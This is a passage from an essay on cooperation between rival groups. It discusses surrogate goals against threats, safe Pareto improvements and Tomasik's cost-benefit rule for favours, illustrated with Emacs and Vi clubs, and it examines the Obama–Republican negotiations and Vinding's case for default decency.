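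They think such threats are worth trying hard to prevent, even if that means giving up a lot. A law against extortion might prevent them, but they doubt that every group would accept one or that it would last. A group that expects to gain from threats has a reason to oppose it. They say they haven't studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. Their argument shows that even rare threats could matter a great deal, but they don't estimate how often anyone would carry one out.

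### Making failed threats less harmful

In 2018 Tobias Baumann, a researcher on reducing future suffering, proposed a way to limit the damage from threats without preventing them. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra aim that gives threateners something harmless to target. His example is an aversion to platinum spheres with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. If Victoria came to dread such a sphere as much as the waste of meat, Paul could threaten to make one. If she refused and he carried out the threat, no additional animals would suffer.

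For this to work, Victoria must respond to threats about spheres the same way she would to threats about animals. If she is less likely to pay, Paul will go back to threatening animals, and if she is more likely to pay, she will attract more threats. Making spheres must also cost Paul no more than carrying out the original threat. If both conditions hold, he has no reason to object, because he is as likely to get his money as before.

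The hardest part is making Paul believe it. Victoria can say that she dreads platinum spheres, but he has good reason to suspect she made this up to protect the animals. People can't easily choose to care about something new, so the idea works better for agents who can change their own goals and show others that they have, or who can send a representative with fixed instructions to bargain for them.

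Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version in 2021, called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change the instructions they give their representatives so that neither party is worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. The parties can do this without estimating how likely the talks are to fail.

Suppose the Emacs and Vi clubs each send a representative to settle who gets the best spot at the fair. If both representatives insist on having it, the clubs wreck each other's booths, and each club loses 10 points. The clubs could tell their representatives to bargain exactly as before, but agree that if both insist, they will hold a shouting match instead, in which each club loses only 1 point. If the talks would have failed a tenth of the time, each club's expected loss from failed talks falls from 1 point to 0.1, and the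 outcome is the same as before when the talks succeed.

The representatives must dread the shouting match as much as they dreaded the wrecked booths. Otherwise they will insist more often, because failing to agree now does less harm. If they both insisted every time, each club would lose 1 point at every fair, the same as its average loss before, and they would never reach a settlement. Even when the new instructions work perfectly, they don't make the terms fairer. If the Emacs representative used to give way whenever the Vi club threatened to wreck the booths, he will still give way.

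## Deciding how much help to give

Most groups can neither seize what they want from a rival nor ignore that rival, so they have to decide how much help to offer. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik starts from an ideal case in which every agreement is certain to hold and each side can transfer value to the other without loss. The Emacs club should then help the Vi club whenever the Vi club would gain more than the Emacs club would lose. For example, if the Emacs club loses 4 points by lending a projector and the Vi club gains 10, the Vi club can transfer 7 points in return, leaving both clubs 3 points ahead.

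In practice, much of the benefit never comes back. Let B be what the help is worth to the recipient, C what it costs the helper, and r the fraction of B that eventually returns to the helper. Tomasik doesn't give a formula, but his reasoning fits a simple one, which is that help pays when

rB > C.

If the club gives up 1 unit of value to do a favour worth 20 to the recipient, it benefits overall if more than 5 percent of that 20 comes back. If it gives up 10 units to do a favour worth 12, more than 83 percent must come back. Both favours create value, so in the ideal case the club should do both.

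Nobody knows r precisely, which is the main argument for favours that help the recipient a lot and take little from the giver. If the Emacs club is sure only that r is somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, it can do the first favour without thinking further and should refuse the second. Doing the first favour also risks little if the club is wrong about r. Twenty such favours use up 20 of its points, so it breaks even if the Vi club returns the full value of just one. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls this pre-emptive trade, and recommends favours that take about five minutes, such as introducing two people. Visible favours are better still, because r can't be high if the recipient rarely notices the help.

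The same calculation applies to holding back. If covering the Vi club's posters would gain the Emacs club 1 point and lose the Vi club 20, a 5 percent return is again enough to make restraint worthwhile. The Vi club won't thank the Emacs club for leaving its posters alone, so the return is mostly the retaliation that the Emacs club avoids. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* proposes nearly the same two rules for cooperation with distant agents who reason alike: to help considerably when doing so requires little sacrifice, and not to do harm for small gains. It adds that the rules would suit people who only want an easy way to cooperate with their neighbours.

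### Costs that are easy to leave out

If the helper dislikes what the recipient stands for, the recipient's success is part of what the helper loses by helping. The Emacs club loses 10 points by organising the fair, and half of that loss comes from the Vi club's extra sign-ups. If the Emacs club forgot to count those sign-ups, it would think it needed a return of 40 percent, when it needs 80 percent.

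Suppose the helper counts a fraction h of the recipient's gain, B, as a loss. Helping is then worthwhile only if r is greater than C/B + h, where C now includes only the time and money spent.

| Favour | Return needed if h = 0 | If h = 0.1 | If h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, worth 20 | 5% | 15% | 55% |
| Costs 5, worth 20 | 25% | 35% | 75% |
| Costs 10, worth 12 | 83% | 93% | 133% |

In the last case, the recipient would have to return more than it had gained. The first row is more troubling for Tomasik's rule of thumb. Between hostile groups, even a favour that takes no time or money needs a return of more than 50 percent when h is one half, so it is not enough for a favour to be easy to give. The helper can avoid this problem by choosing help that does little for the cause it opposes. For example, the Emacs club might drive the Vi club's members home after the fair, which they would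 appreciate but which wouldn't bring Vi any sign-ups.

Tomasik suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept other people's ambitions to colonise space, so long as the colonisers work harder to reduce the suffering that this would cause. Acceptance takes no effort, but if colonisation multiplied suffering, it could be extremely harmful by the values of those who accepted it. His condition is therefore important, and it makes the arrangement more of a trade than a favour.

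Negotiating and checking also take time. Suppose the Emacs club can expect to get back 30 percent of a favour's value without an agreement, or 60 percent if it spends 4 points' worth of time on meetings. The meetings are worthwhile only if the favour is worth more than about 13 points to the Vi club. For a smaller favour, the Emacs club should either do it without an agreement and hope for something in return, or not do it.

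### What counts as a return

The return on a favour depends on several factors. Suppose the Vi club has an 80 percent chance of noticing the help, and a 50 percent chance of recognising it as a favour rather than a sign that the Emacs club has come to like Vi. The clubs have a 90 percent chance of dealing with each other again, and the Vi club then repays half of what it received. Multiplying these figures gives an r of 18 percent, though none of them looks especially low. The second is the easiest to improve, since the Emacs club can say why it is helping.

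A group should count a returned favour only to the extent that its own help made the favour more likely. This applies counterfactual trust, discussed earlier, to returned favours. If the Vi club would lend a table next year with probability 0.6 after being helped and 0.4 otherwise, helping raises the chance of getting a table by 20 percentage points.

It is also easy to count one repayment several times. Tomasik lists repeated dealings and gratitude as separate reasons to be nice, but both may lead the Vi club to lend the same table. Suppose each motive alone would make the club lend it 30 percent of the time. The chance of getting the table is then 51 percent if the motives work independently and 30 percent if they always occur together, both below the 60 percent you would get by adding the two chances. It is safer to list the possible benefits, such as a table from the Vi club or a donation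 from an onlooker, and estimate the chance of each from all motives combined.

People may underestimate how often their opponents would repay their trust. In *Political Identity and Trust*, Hernandez and Minor (2015) had 485 American Democrats and Republicans play a game for real money. The first player could take $5 for each of them or let the second player decide. The second player could then split the money equally, at $10 each, or keep $14 and leave the first with nothing. Trusting the second player earns more on average if the chance of an equal split is above 50 percent. Participants expected equal splits about 60 percent of the time, and about 40 percent took the safe $5. Democrats and Republicans alike split the money equally almost 80 percent of the time, which made trusting worth about $8. When the researchers told new participants the true rates, Democrats became slightly more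 optimistic but Republicans didn't, and hardly anyone behaved differently.

The 80 percent figure is probably too high for rival organisations, because a player who returned the trust gave up $4 but did nothing to advance the other party's cause. Attitudes may also have hardened since. Whitt, Yanus and colleagues surveyed 1,210 Americans in May 2019 for *Tribalism in America* and found a larger bias against the other party than earlier studies had, in both trusting and giving. But the money in their games was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by snubbing their opponents.

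### When to stop

Tomasik doesn't say how many times a rival must fail to return a favour before a group should stop helping it. Suppose the Emacs club thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Vi club returns 70 percent of favours in full, and a 40 percent chance that it returns only 10 percent.

| Favours that Vi has failed to return | Chance that Vi is the reliable kind | Expected return on the next favour | Most that Emacs should give up for a favour worth 20 |
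|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 46% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 14% | 19% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 13% | 2.6 |

After the second disappointment, the Emacs club should stop doing favours that cost 5. By this calculation it should never stop doing favours that cost 1, because even an unreliable Vi club returns enough of them.

That last result doesn't account for how the Vi club will react. If the Vi club gets favours whatever it does, it has no reason to return them. Tomasik warns that helping people who only take encourages them, and 80,000 Hours recommends withholding help from those who repeatedly fail to cooperate. 80,000 Hours cites the psychologist Adam Grant, who found that the most successful people in many organisations are generous helpers, but that some generous people do badly, partly because others exploit them. A club may therefore be better off withholding even a favour that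 would otherwise be worth doing, if the rival is likely to notice and change its behaviour.

### Obama and the Republicans

Tomasik concludes from what he sees as President Obama's unreturned concessions to Republicans that someone in this position has to go on the offensive.

Some of the record supports him. Godet (2012) reports in *The Limits of Presidential Power* that Obama often met moderate Republicans to win them over, but none voted for the final version of his health care law. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, later said that Republicans had worked hard to "keep our fingerprints off of these proposals." Straub, in *McConnell may have won the politics*, quotes his explanation that voters would take a bipartisan bill as a sign that the parties had settled their differences.

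The political scientist Frances Lee explains why this made sense for the Republicans. When either party could win the next election, a party that votes for its rival's bills has a harder time telling voters why they should replace that rival. For decades after the New Deal, Republicans in Congress saw little chance of winning a majority, so they were more willing to trade their votes for changes to a bill. Since about 1980, both parties have had a realistic chance of winning control. Lee adds, in an interview with Fitch in *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, that a party expecting to win soon would rather wait and dictate the terms. Close competition gives a governing party a reason to share power, but it can also give the opposition a reason to reject its offers.

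On Lee's account, Obama's concessions may have been worth something to Republicans, but he wanted their votes in return, and giving them would have hurt the party at the next election. Tomasik would still be right that Obama should have stopped making concessions, but going on the offensive would not have made those votes any less damaging to Republicans. Lee's explanation should apply equally to Democrats in opposition. It is hard to say how much of the conflict it explains, because the parties also moved apart ideologically, and Lee thinks both causes matter.

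Obama did get some of what he wanted. Roll Call's *McConnell Brags About His Bipartisan Street Cred* (2013) reports McConnell telling a constituent that he had brokered all three major deals with the administration, on the debt limit, the payroll tax and the "fiscal cliff" of tax rises and spending cuts due at the end of 2012. In the debt limit deal, Republicans got large spending cuts, and Obama got a limit high enough to avoid another fight during his re-election campaign. Curry and Lee's *Unified or divided government?* (2020) counts the fiscal cliff agreement and the budget that followed in 2013 as deals that gave each party some of what it wanted. It also finds that about 90 percent of new laws still pass the House with a majority of each party in favour.

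Each of these deals put both sides' gains into the same agreement, so neither side had to rely on the other's gratitude. The deals don't show that Republicans were repaying earlier kindness, since in the debt limit talks they were threatening to let the government default. A group whose favours go unreturned can stop doing favours and still make trades like these.

### Vinding's stronger default

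Tomasik recommends cooperation case by case, while Vinding recommends it as a general approach. He means both ordinary decency towards everyone and a willingness to compromise with people who have other values. He gives four main reasons. First, groups can gain from compromise. Second, a friendly atmosphere helps a movement recruit people and work together. Third, most people would support preventing intense suffering if it took almost no effort, and hostility wastes this support. Fourth, hatred and polarisation make it more likely that someone will one day cause suffering on a vast scale.

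All four reasons are instrumental, so none requires giving weight to a rival's values. But the last two depend on what the agent wants. Vinding mainly wants to reduce suffering, so he benefits directly from a less hateful world and from nearly everyone partly sharing his aim. The Emacs club benefits from a less hateful world only if hatred threatens Emacs, and it can't count on the public to care about text editors.

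Much of the benefit Vinding describes comes from people other than the recipient, which makes the case for decency stronger than the case for concessions. Being polite to the Vi club takes almost no effort, and every onlooker can see it, so it may be worthwhile even if Vi never returns a favour. A large concession is usually worthwhile only if Vi itself does something in return. The Emacs club can therefore stop making concessions to an uncooperative rival but stay civil.

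Lee's work casts some doubt on Vinding's claim about recruitment. She describes fear as a great mobiliser, and both parties in Congress have hired many more communications staff as competition between them has grown. They evidently think that attacking the other side brings in support. Attacks may work less well for a small altruistic movement, because someone put off by an angry charity can give to a different one or to none, while a voter who dislikes one big American party has only one other to turn to. Vinding does not measure how much support decency attracts, and he accepts that people can be too cooperative, out of conformity or fear of confrontation.
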